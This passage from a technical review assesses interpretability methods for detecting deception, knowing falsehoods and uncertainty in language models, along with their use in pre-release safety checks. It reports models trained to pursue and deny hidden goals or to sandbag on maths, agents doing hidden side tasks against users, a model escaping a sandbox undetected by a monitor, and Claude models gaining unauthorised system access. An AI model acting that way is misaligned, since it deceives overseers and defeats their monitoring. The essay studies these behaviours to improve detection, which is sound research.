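An obvious possible explanation for the failure to stop the lies is that the steering coefficients were too large. Berg and colleagues describe ±0.6 as the range in which Goodfire's latents are most stable, and DeLeeuw and colleagues went well beyond it. In one of their examples, the output became incoherent with a latent labelled "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" at +1. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results in Llama 3.1 8B, also found that steering was sensitive to the size of the coefficient, the layer and the context. If large coefficients caused the failure, it is weak evidence about steering with smaller ones, and the consciousness result is unaffected. But if the steering had damaged the model, the text should have been broken, and with the "tactical deception" latent at −1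 the model produced a coherent lie, so damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Alternatively, the game may have left little room for steering to change how often the model lies. Responsiveness, the factor in Shafran and Geva's formula that shrinks when a behaviour is almost certain or very rare, is about 0.10 if the model lies in 99% of unsteered games. It is 0.50 if the model calls itself conscious half the time, so steering of the same strength has five times the effect. If so, the latents might influence lying after all, and a game in which the model lies about half the time would be a better test. The same reasoning weakens one of Berg and colleagues' controls, because after the other prompts the model may deny being conscious so consistently that steering of this strength could not change its answer.

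The latents might also have misleading labels. One of the six in the consciousness study is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". On a literal reading, strengthening it should make the model pass itself off as human, but it made the model deny being conscious more often. Berg and colleagues explain this by treating the denials as the role-play, because developers train models to give them. Alternatively, the latent may do something its label doesn't describe, such as bring back the voice of a standard AI assistant. The effect on the model's answers would then be real, but it wouldn't be evidence about honesty. This would support DeLeeuw and colleagues' complaint about automatic labels, but their failure to stop the lies would reveal nothing about latents that do control lying.

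Finally, steering the model in almost any direction might change its answer to such an unusual question. Suppression and amplification had opposite effects, which is evidence against simple damage to the model, but a random latent could also favour "yes" in one direction and "no" in the other. If steering random latents with equal strength produced similar swings, the consciousness result would no longer be evidence of a link to deception. The negative result on lying would stand, because there was no effect for random latents to explain.

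The TruthfulQA results are inconclusive. The text gives no score for the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether suppression made the model more truthful or whether steering in both directions made it less truthful, but by different amounts.

Someone could separate these explanations by running both tasks with the same latents at several coefficients, comparing the results with those from random latents of equal strength, and checking whether the text stays intact. Without these tests, neither study shows whether the "tactical deception" latent has anything to do with deception.

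### When the examples themselves are in doubt

Test cases for deception are especially hard to label correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception therefore requires claims about what the model believes and wants, which the model's text alone may not support.

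They describe three ways an apparent example of deception can go wrong. First, the behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes tactics with a sceptical owner. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead her.

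A model may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues discuss MASK, a benchmark for honesty in which one prompt gives the model the role of a guard who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including a description of its own posture, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts looked real, the more capable models mostly found them unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have made the models suspicious, so their answers don't prove that they had noticed anything unrealistic before being asked. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility of role-playing in the insider trading scenario that DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted, and this concern applies even more clearly to a game in which the model is told to win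 ruthlessly.

The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting Gemini to drop the claim was very hard. A benchmark would mark the claim as a lie because Gemini identifies itself correctly elsewhere, but "sincere mistake" might be a better description.

Suppose a test set contains 100 responses labeled as lies, of which 70 are role-play and 30 are strategic deception. Monitor A flags 90% of the role-play and 20% of the strategic deception, while Monitor B flags 10% of the role-play and 90% of the strategic deception. Monitor A would score 69% overall and Monitor B 34%, even though Monitor B detects far more of the strategic deception.

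| | Role-play flagged | Strategic deception flagged | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% |
| Monitor B | 7 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 34% |

An evaluator who trusts the marks will choose monitor A, although monitor B is far better at detecting what she is worried about.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. They also question whether all deception has a common internal mechanism for a detector to find. A chess program may often make a certain kind of attack without having any component that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search. Deception in a language model could similarly be spread across separate mechanisms.

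### Keeping a secret as an example of deception

The choice of examples also determines what a steering result means. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) defines deception as withholding information because the user told the model to. In the paper's test, the prompt gives Qwen3-4B a secret word to keep hidden, and then someone asks for it. The response counts as deceptive unless it reveals the word, so a polite refusal would count as deception although it contains no lie.

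Lim and colleagues used transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from its input, using a few active latents as an SAE does. Researchers can then trace how latents in one layer influence those in later layers. Lim and colleagues traced these connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and kept 112 latents that changed the outcome when they steered with them. They steered each latent using multiples of its current value, with six times the value to strengthen it and minus four times to reverse it.

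Reversing the ten most common of these latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. This effect is convincing because a damaged model would be unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary string such as "xhf2l1jk" by accident. Strengthening the latents gave a weaker result. It turned 21% of the revealing responses into "deceptive" ones, but broken text without the word would also count as deceptive. It also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, the opposite of what we would expect from the labels.

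Lim and colleagues drew their comparison groups from the remaining 102 latents on the same list rather than the whole dictionary. These comparisons show that the top ten matter more than other latents with a similar effect. Without random latents, they can't show how much of the effect would come from steering with any latents. Lim and colleagues also used the same 100 prompts throughout and only one steering strength. They probably found a group of latents that helps Qwen follow an instruction to keep a secret. The refund chatbot has no such instruction, so these latents may play no part in its false promises.

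### Probes for statements a model believes false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond to Smith and colleagues' challenge by choosing an easier target. They use probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. This means researchers don't have to establish an intention to deceive. But the probes aren't meant to detect true statements that mislead, such as the chatbot telling the customer that refunds usually take three days without mentioning that it hasn't sent this one.

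They still have to establish what the model believes, and they accept any of three kinds of evidence:

1. **The conversation contains clear evidence.** A payment record shows that no refund was sent, for example, and the chatbot then claims to have sent it.
2. **The model answers differently without pressure.** It gives one answer to a neutral question and another when the prompt gives it a reason to lie.
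3. **Training instilled the belief.** The model performs well on training data that it could only have learned by taking the statement as true.

The training set, FIBS, mainly uses the first kind, because the mark then depends on the text and not on the model. It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters of them add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation, and the model's "yes" or "no" is either true or false. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the marks are wrong, taking Claude Fable 5's judgement as correct. This figure measures how well the marks follow their definition, not whether a model in a made-up scenario believes the scenario. That question applies to FIBS because MASK is one of its sources.

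The probes read raw activations from six layers. Some are linear, and the most flexible is a small neural network that combines information across tokens and layers. Follow-up questions also let the probes monitor an agent's actions, which are neither true nor false in themselves. After each action, the monitor inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

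In SHADE-Arena, an agent works on an ordinary task, and in some runs it also has instructions to carry out a hidden task against the user's wishes. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, a similar test. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, respectively. The differences are larger at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of 1% per step, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

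These are good results for monitoring, with some complications. The researchers set the threshold on the test data. If false alarms were independent across steps, an honest agent that takes 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. In BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. The agents had been instructed to do the hidden task, so Smith and colleagues' question about reflexes and role-play is still unanswered.

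### Beliefs that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which the same words could be honest from one model and a lie from another. In one test, they chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model followed the hint, they counted its answer as a knowing falsehood. The most flexible probe scored nearly perfectly on all but the smallest models.

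In another test, they asked models from China 90 politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Another language model judged which answers were false, and the researchers dropped the answers it was less sure about, which makes the task easier than live monitoring. The judge also assessed only whether an answer was false, so the researchers had to infer what the tested model believed from what it probably learned in training.

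The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish false denials of a goal from true ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 and was above 0.90 for five of the eight models. But a simpler method, which measured a model's tendency to admit or deny lying from the probabilities of its possible answers, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

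For two of the models, it is hard to tell whether the probe is wrong or the labels used to score it are. One of these models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When the model denied the goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an evaluator who tested only with a free account would have missed the goal.

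The other model deliberately underperforms in maths, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was 0.63. Again the researchers suspect that the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that context. This kind of explanation could be given for any failure, because the probe's failure might be the only sign that the belief is missing. The researchers therefore looked for other evidence, and found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This fits their explanation, but the probe could also have improved because it works better when the conversation contains the evidence, as it did in most of the probe's training data.

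### Lies unlike the training examples

A probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect another, with or without a dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared the two approaches in Gemma 2 27B, at layer 31 of 46, using raw activations and a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents. The probes learned from 1,000 examples in a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests involved four other kinds of lie. For comparison, the study also trained "upper-bound" probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression in each case:

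| Lie | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: latents | Upper bound: activations | Upper bound: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| About knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| A wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

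Latents and raw activations performed about equally well, though the study did not test the small differences for significance. The dictionary didn't lose much of the signal, but it didn't make the signal easier to find either. The training examples mattered far more. The upper-bound probes also had the advantage of using activations taken after a follow-up question about deception. But probes trained on other lies scored only 0.41 to 0.58 with the same follow-up question, so the question alone doesn't explain the gap.

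On denials of hazardous knowledge, the probes did worse than guessing. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, most scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually rated the lies as more honest than the true answers. The study's interpretation is that the model represents such denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. A cue could also explain the low scores. These denials may resemble ordinary safety refusals, which a probe could have learned to treat as honest.

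The labels that classify responses as deceptive may also be part of the problem. The identity test follows a design that Smith and colleagues criticised on the grounds that a prompt about identity can change what the model believes. They also questioned an earlier version of the hazardous-question test, in which Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so deliberately, so it was not really trying to deceive.

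Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 160 times as many training examples as the other study, from many more settings, and their probes transferred much better. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone. An evaluator with a small training set should expect the probe to work mainly on lies similar to those in the set. For the refund chatbot, the evaluator would do best to train the probe on false promises about payments and hold out at least one other kind of lie for testing.

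## Claims about detecting uncertainty

A chatbot that makes a false statement may be guessing rather than lying. Developers would like a monitor that detects guesses, so that someone can check them before a customer acts on them. But "uncertainty" can mean several things, and a monitor for one of them may miss another.

### Four meanings of uncertainty

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the options. A detector might track any of these:

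1. **Spread.** The model divides its probability among several answers. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1.39 if four answers are equally likely.
2. **Error.** The model gives the wrong answer.
3. **Unanswerability.** The model lacks the information the question calls for, for example because the user told it to rely on a passage that doesn't name the capital.
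4. **Hedging.** The reply contains words such as "I'm not sure".

Each can occur without the other three:

| Reply | Model's probabilities | Entropy | What is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | Canberra 40%, Sydney 35%, Melbourne 20%, Perth 5% | 1.21 | Spread |
| "Sydney." | Sydney 97%, the others 1% each | 0.17 | Error |
| "Canberra", from a passage about coral reefs | Canberra 97%, the others 1% each | 0.17 | Unanswerability |
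| "Canberra, I think, but please check." | Canberra 97%, the others 1% each | 0.17 | Hedging |

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the confident "Sydney" answer, tested how well different signals separate right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, measures of output uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64, while probes on activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, the gap almost disappeared in Qwen2-7B. Output uncertainty can therefore be a good guide to error on ordinary questions but a poor one when the model is confidently wrong. The probes were tested on prepared answers, so these scores may not hold for answers the model generates itself.

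How much a model hedges is only loosely related to how much its answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" hedges heavily, but its answers all mean the same thing. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) reports that steering along a single direction raises or lowers hedging. The paper also measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers to each question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between hedging and this variation was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three question sets.

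Many detectors mix these properties. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 14 methods for dealing with hallucinations and found that the detection methods among them flagged openly hesitant replies more often than confident errors. Only 23% of the papers it audited treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks.

### Exam questions sorted by confidence and correctness

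Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate latents for spread and error. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Half the questions served to find latents and half to test them. An answer counted as confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest, and the researchers left out the middle half:

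| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

Using published dictionaries for every layer, they compared each latent's activity in group C (uncertain right answers) and group A (confident right answers). They then compared group B (confident wrong answers) with group A. They labeled a latent "pure uncertainty" if it was significantly more active in C than in A but not in B than in A, "pure incorrectness" if the reverse was true, and "confounded" if it was significantly more active in both B and C than in A. Neither comparison used group D, the uncertain wrong answers.

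To see what the latents do, they set some of them to zero at the last token and measured the change in accuracy and entropy:

| Group | Latents in Llama | Latents in Gemma | Effect of suppression on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single latent cost 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | Single latents changed it by −0.03 points on average in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma |
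| Confounded | 102 | 934 | A selected set added 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the three groups are essential, inert and harmful, respectively. But the table compares a worst case, an average and a selected set. Of the 160 pure uncertainty latents they tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed one at a time without reducing accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together barely changed it, so "essential" describes only some of the group. The strongest pure uncertainty latents also separated their two sets of answers far more sharply than the others, with a Cohen's d above 6 compared with less than 0.8, so the experiment partly compares strong latents with weak ones.

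The result for confounded latents has better controls. The researchers kept 55 Llama latents that lowered entropy without reducing accuracy on the first half of the questions, then suppressed them together on the second half. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, or about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021. Suppressing random latents that passed the same screen had almost no effect. The gains also carried over to two other question sets, although in Gemma the gain on MMLU was only about 14 questions.

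It is less clear whether the model improved. Its average entropy fell by 75%, from 0.82 to 0.21. If entropy were the same on every question and the model split the remaining probability equally among the other answers, 0.82 would correspond to about 76% probability on the top answer, and 0.21 to about 96%. The model became far more confident but still got 37% of questions wrong. When the researchers selected latents by entropy alone, entropy fell by nearly the same amount, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points. An operator who monitored only entropy could not have distinguished the helpful intervention from the harmful one.

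### A control that cannot fail

Patel and colleagues also ran the procedure without suppressing any latents and found no change in accuracy or entropy. They take this as confirmation that their effects come from the chosen latents and not from reconstruction error. But their method replaces the activation x with:

x′ = x + (x̂′ − x̂)

Here x̂ is the ordinary reconstruction and x̂′ is the reconstruction with the chosen latents set to zero. If no latent is set to zero, the two reconstructions are identical and x′ equals x, so the control would pass with any dictionary, including a random one.

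Adding back only the difference is a sensible design because it keeps the reconstruction error out of the intervention. It also leaves whatever the dictionary missed in the activation. If most of the information about the model's mistakes is there or in other latents, the model can still use it after the pure incorrectness latents are suppressed. The lack of effect from suppressing them is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles its mistakes.

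### Moving the confidence cut-off

The quarter cut-offs were a choice, so Patel and colleagues repeated the sorting with a split at the median, which brings back the middle half of the questions:

| Group | Kept their category in Llama | Kept their category in Gemma | Size of the group at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 38.7% | 61.1% | 54% smaller in Llama, 29% in Gemma |
| Pure incorrectness | 7.5% | 16.4% | 65% smaller in Llama, 48% in Gemma |
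| Confounded | 90.2% | 63.1% | 4.6 times as large in Llama, 2.9 times in Gemma |

Only about 19 of Llama's 255 pure incorrectness latents kept the label. The confounded group kept most of its members, but this is weak evidence of stability because the group more than quadrupled in size. Only about a fifth of Llama's confounded latents at the median had that label under the original cut-offs.

Most of the pure incorrectness latents that changed category became confounded. One likely reason is that a latent can miss a significance threshold by chance. Suppose a latent is weakly linked to both spread and error and has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests were independent, it would pass both 64% of the time and exactly one 32% of the time. A third of the latents that passed at least one test would then be wrongly labeled "pure", and many of them would become confounded when tested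 on larger groups of questions.

The median split also makes the comparisons less reliable because, within the confident half, wrong answers probably have higher entropy than right ones. A latent that tracks only entropy could therefore pass the test for error.

Patel and colleagues defend their conclusion on the grounds that they ran the suppression tests on latents chosen with the strict cut-offs, which are the ones most clearly distinct from the confounded group. In their view, the threshold therefore doesn't explain why suppressing the cleanest incorrectness signal had no effect. They also argue that nobody could identify confounded latents without a procedure that also finds the two pure groups. The first argument supports the result for the latents they suppressed, but it doesn't establish that the model has a separate set of latents for being wrong, since more than nine in ten of Llama's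 incorrectness latents are no longer classified that way under another reasonable cut-off.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested thousands of latents at p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 latents with no link to correctness, about 250 would pass in the required direction by chance, nearly as many as are in Llama's pure incorrectness group. Suppressing these latents would also have no effect. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole group, because chance findings would mostly have dropped out at the median instead of becoming confounded.

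### Predicting errors from three latents

Patel and colleagues' most practical result is a classifier that uses three confounded latents at layer 18 of Llama to predict whether an answer is right, with an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only when the predicted chance of being right was at least 60%, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answered every question. Offering the model "I don't know" as a fifth option raised accuracy only to 64%.

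The entropy of the model's own answer did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, so an operator who can see the answer probabilities would probably do about as well by declining the highest-entropy answers. Since Patel and colleagues chose these latents partly for their link to entropy, the latents may predict errors mainly by duplicating information already in the output. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found a wider gap in Gemma 2 2B. A score for how strongly the active latents point in opposing directions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

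A better test is to combine the signals and check whether the internal one improves detection. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) ran this test with raw activations on cybersecurity questions. Its baseline combined the answer text, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and other information available without reading activations. In the version with the fullest record of the response, adding the activations raised Llama's AUROC by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

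The advantage of probes over output signals may be larger for confident errors, which matter most because nothing in the reply warns the user. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models financial questions and called an answer confident if eight repeated attempts all agreed with it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers on the main question set were confident and wrong. Among the confident answers, probes on raw activations detected errors with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best single output signal reached 0.55 to 0.62. These models' activations therefore contained information about confident errors, even though Patel and colleagues' pure incorrectness latents predicted errors at close to chance. A probe on a randomly initialised model reached about 0.63 in a pilot, so part of the probes' score does not depend on what the models learned in training. Moving a probe from one set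 of financial questions to another also lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

### Questions without an answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied the third target, whether a question is answerable. They searched Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, which pairs each question with a short passage. At layer 31, the best single latents had about 80% accuracy, and a linear probe on raw activations had about 90%. These accuracies aren't comparable with the AUROCs above.

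The researchers then tried the same latents and probes on other kinds of unanswerable question:

- A passage doesn't contain what the question asks for.
- A yes-or-no question comes with a passage that belongs to a different but similar question.
- An equation includes a variable without a value.
- A question asks for the age of a person with a made-up name, where the answerable version names a film star.

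Neither the latents nor the probe transferred consistently to new kinds of question. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20. Some latents worked on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the top latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The probe's performance on new kinds of question also varied considerably with which SQuAD questions it was trained on. Combining up to five latents helped on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent elsewhere.

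When the researchers searched each question set separately, they found latents for each that were more than 80% accurate. These were different from the latents found by searching on SQuAD, and Heindrich and colleagues suggest that splitting and the way SAEs are trained may explain why that search missed them. The target may also combine different tasks, since noticing that a variable has no value is different from failing to recognise a name, and a model could handle the two separately.

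Two further details limit how an evaluator could use these latents. The main results use each latent's value before the SAE sets small values to zero, and the search found fewer useful latents when it used the values after that step. The researchers also searched unofficial dictionaries for a Llama 3 model and found no latent that worked well enough even on the training questions.

### What HalluSAE measures

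The most positive claim comes from Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, who detect hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B with 100 latents. They first picked layers 23 to 35, where the latents' values for wrong answers moved furthest from the average for right ones. Within those layers, they scored each latent by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

score = z · d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

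Here z is the latent's activity, d is its direction, and u is the direction that raises the score of a particular output token. A logistic regression was then trained on the 100 latents with the largest average scores.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the question set it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The best competing method, which uses raw activations, scored 0.84 and 0.79, so the classifier's advantage on new questions was small. The paper's appendix gives the classifier's score as 0.84 instead of 0.80 on what appears to be the same TriviaQA test. Random latents from the same layers scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on TriviaQA, so selecting the latents helped. The paper describes the selected latents as causes of hallucination but reports no experiment that suppresses those latents.

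HalluSAE measures error, one of the four targets. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer, and a person reviewed its verdict. GPT-4o's instructions were to mark irrelevant or incomplete responses as incorrect, so an honest "I don't know" may count as a hallucination, and some of the classifier's score could come from detecting hedging. The results also don't separate confident errors from hesitant ones. A measure of variation in meaning scored 0.72 on TriviaQA, which suggests many of the errors were hesitant. A claim that HalluSAE detects confident errors would require testing it on those errors alone.

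### When the monitor stays silent

Patel and colleagues' three-latent classifier shows how much a deployer can infer from silence. At the 60% threshold it let 3,709 answers through, of which about 694 were wrong. It had flagged 74% of all the wrong answers, along with 31% of the right ones. Silence therefore multiplied the odds of an error by:

0.26 / 0.69 ≈ 0.38

When the classifier doesn't flag an answer to one of these questions, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 38% to 19%. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the classifier worked equally well, the chance would fall from 5% to about 2%.

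The same calculation is too reassuring about the errors a monitor tends to miss. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that come from strong associations from errors that don't. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name next to Chicago may say he was born there, and calling Sydney the capital of Australia is probably a similar mistake. In Llama, detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on errors from strong associations and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

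For the most popular subjects in their data, 52% of answers were right, 14% were errors from association and 34% were other errors. A monitor that flagged all the other errors, and nothing else, would leave 66% of answers unflagged, and 21% of those would be wrong. Errors from association were more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones, so users may encounter them often. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can make the same high-certainty mistake in different settings even when they can give the right answer.

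A monitor that depends on a rare latent can also fail to fire because the wording has changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a GPT-2 latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Rare latents stayed active 65% of the time in dictionaries with 32 active latents and 50% of the time in those with 128.

| The monitor tracks | Silence is some evidence that | It leaves open |
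|---|---|---|
| Spread | The model strongly prefers one answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Error | The reply is unlike the errors in the training data | Confident errors and new topics |
| Unanswerability | The question is unlike the unanswerable ones in the training data | Whether the model used the available information correctly |
| Hedging | The reply will sound confident | Whether that confidence is justified |

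Before treating the absence of an alert as a sign that an answer is correct, a deployer should measure how often the monitor misses confident errors in conversations like their own. They should also compare the monitor's results with the model's answer probabilities on the same cases. In the refund case, the chatbot may show no uncertainty about having sent the money, so only the payment record can confirm whether it did.

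## Interpretability evidence in safety assessments before release

In the refund case, a payment record can show whether the chatbot told the truth. A developer deciding whether to release a model often has no such record for questions such as whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The developer instead has the model's actions, its written reasoning and, increasingly, readings of its activations.

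### Fewer ways to check an internal reading

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on problems where it can help within about 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

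The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published similar findings a day earlier, on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the figures: without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

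AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

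Errors in reading a model's internals matter more when there is less written reasoning to check them against. Suppose one monitor reads a model's reasoning and catches 70% of harmful runs, and a second reads its activations and catches 60% of the runs the first misses. Together they miss 12% of harmful runs. If the second monitor in fact catches nothing, they miss 30%, an increase of 18 percentage points. If the model writes less and the first monitor catches only 30%, the pair misses 28% when the activation monitor works and 70% when it catches nothing, an increase of 42 points.

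A wrong reading can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In mid-2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two alignment problems may need different training. Lindsey points out that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

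### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text, without a dictionary of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation h, which takes the place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
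2. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely.

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h comes from. An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries. To get the summaries, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and adds unknown biases. After this stage, the NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and joint training raised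 the figure to between 60% and 80%.

An NLA's description replaces both an SAE's dictionary and its labels, so a concept doesn't need its own latent and nobody has to guess a latent's meaning from its top examples. But the evaluator also can't separate finding a concept from labeling it. If she distrusts an SAE's label, she can ignore it and train a probe on the latent's activity, whereas with an NLA, she has only the text. The 20% to 40% of the variance missing from the NLA's reconstruction could also include a rare safety concept, just as an SAE's reconstruction error can.

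### Invented details and misleading descriptions

NLAs often invent details. One NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and check them against the original text. A substantial share were false, and in a related measurement the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

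Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details. But repetition can't expose every error, because the same verbaliser reads each token and would repeat any systematic mistake.

The reconstructor can also rebuild an activation well from an incorrect description. In early runs without the training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled while explained variance rose. To test whether the final NLAs used a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

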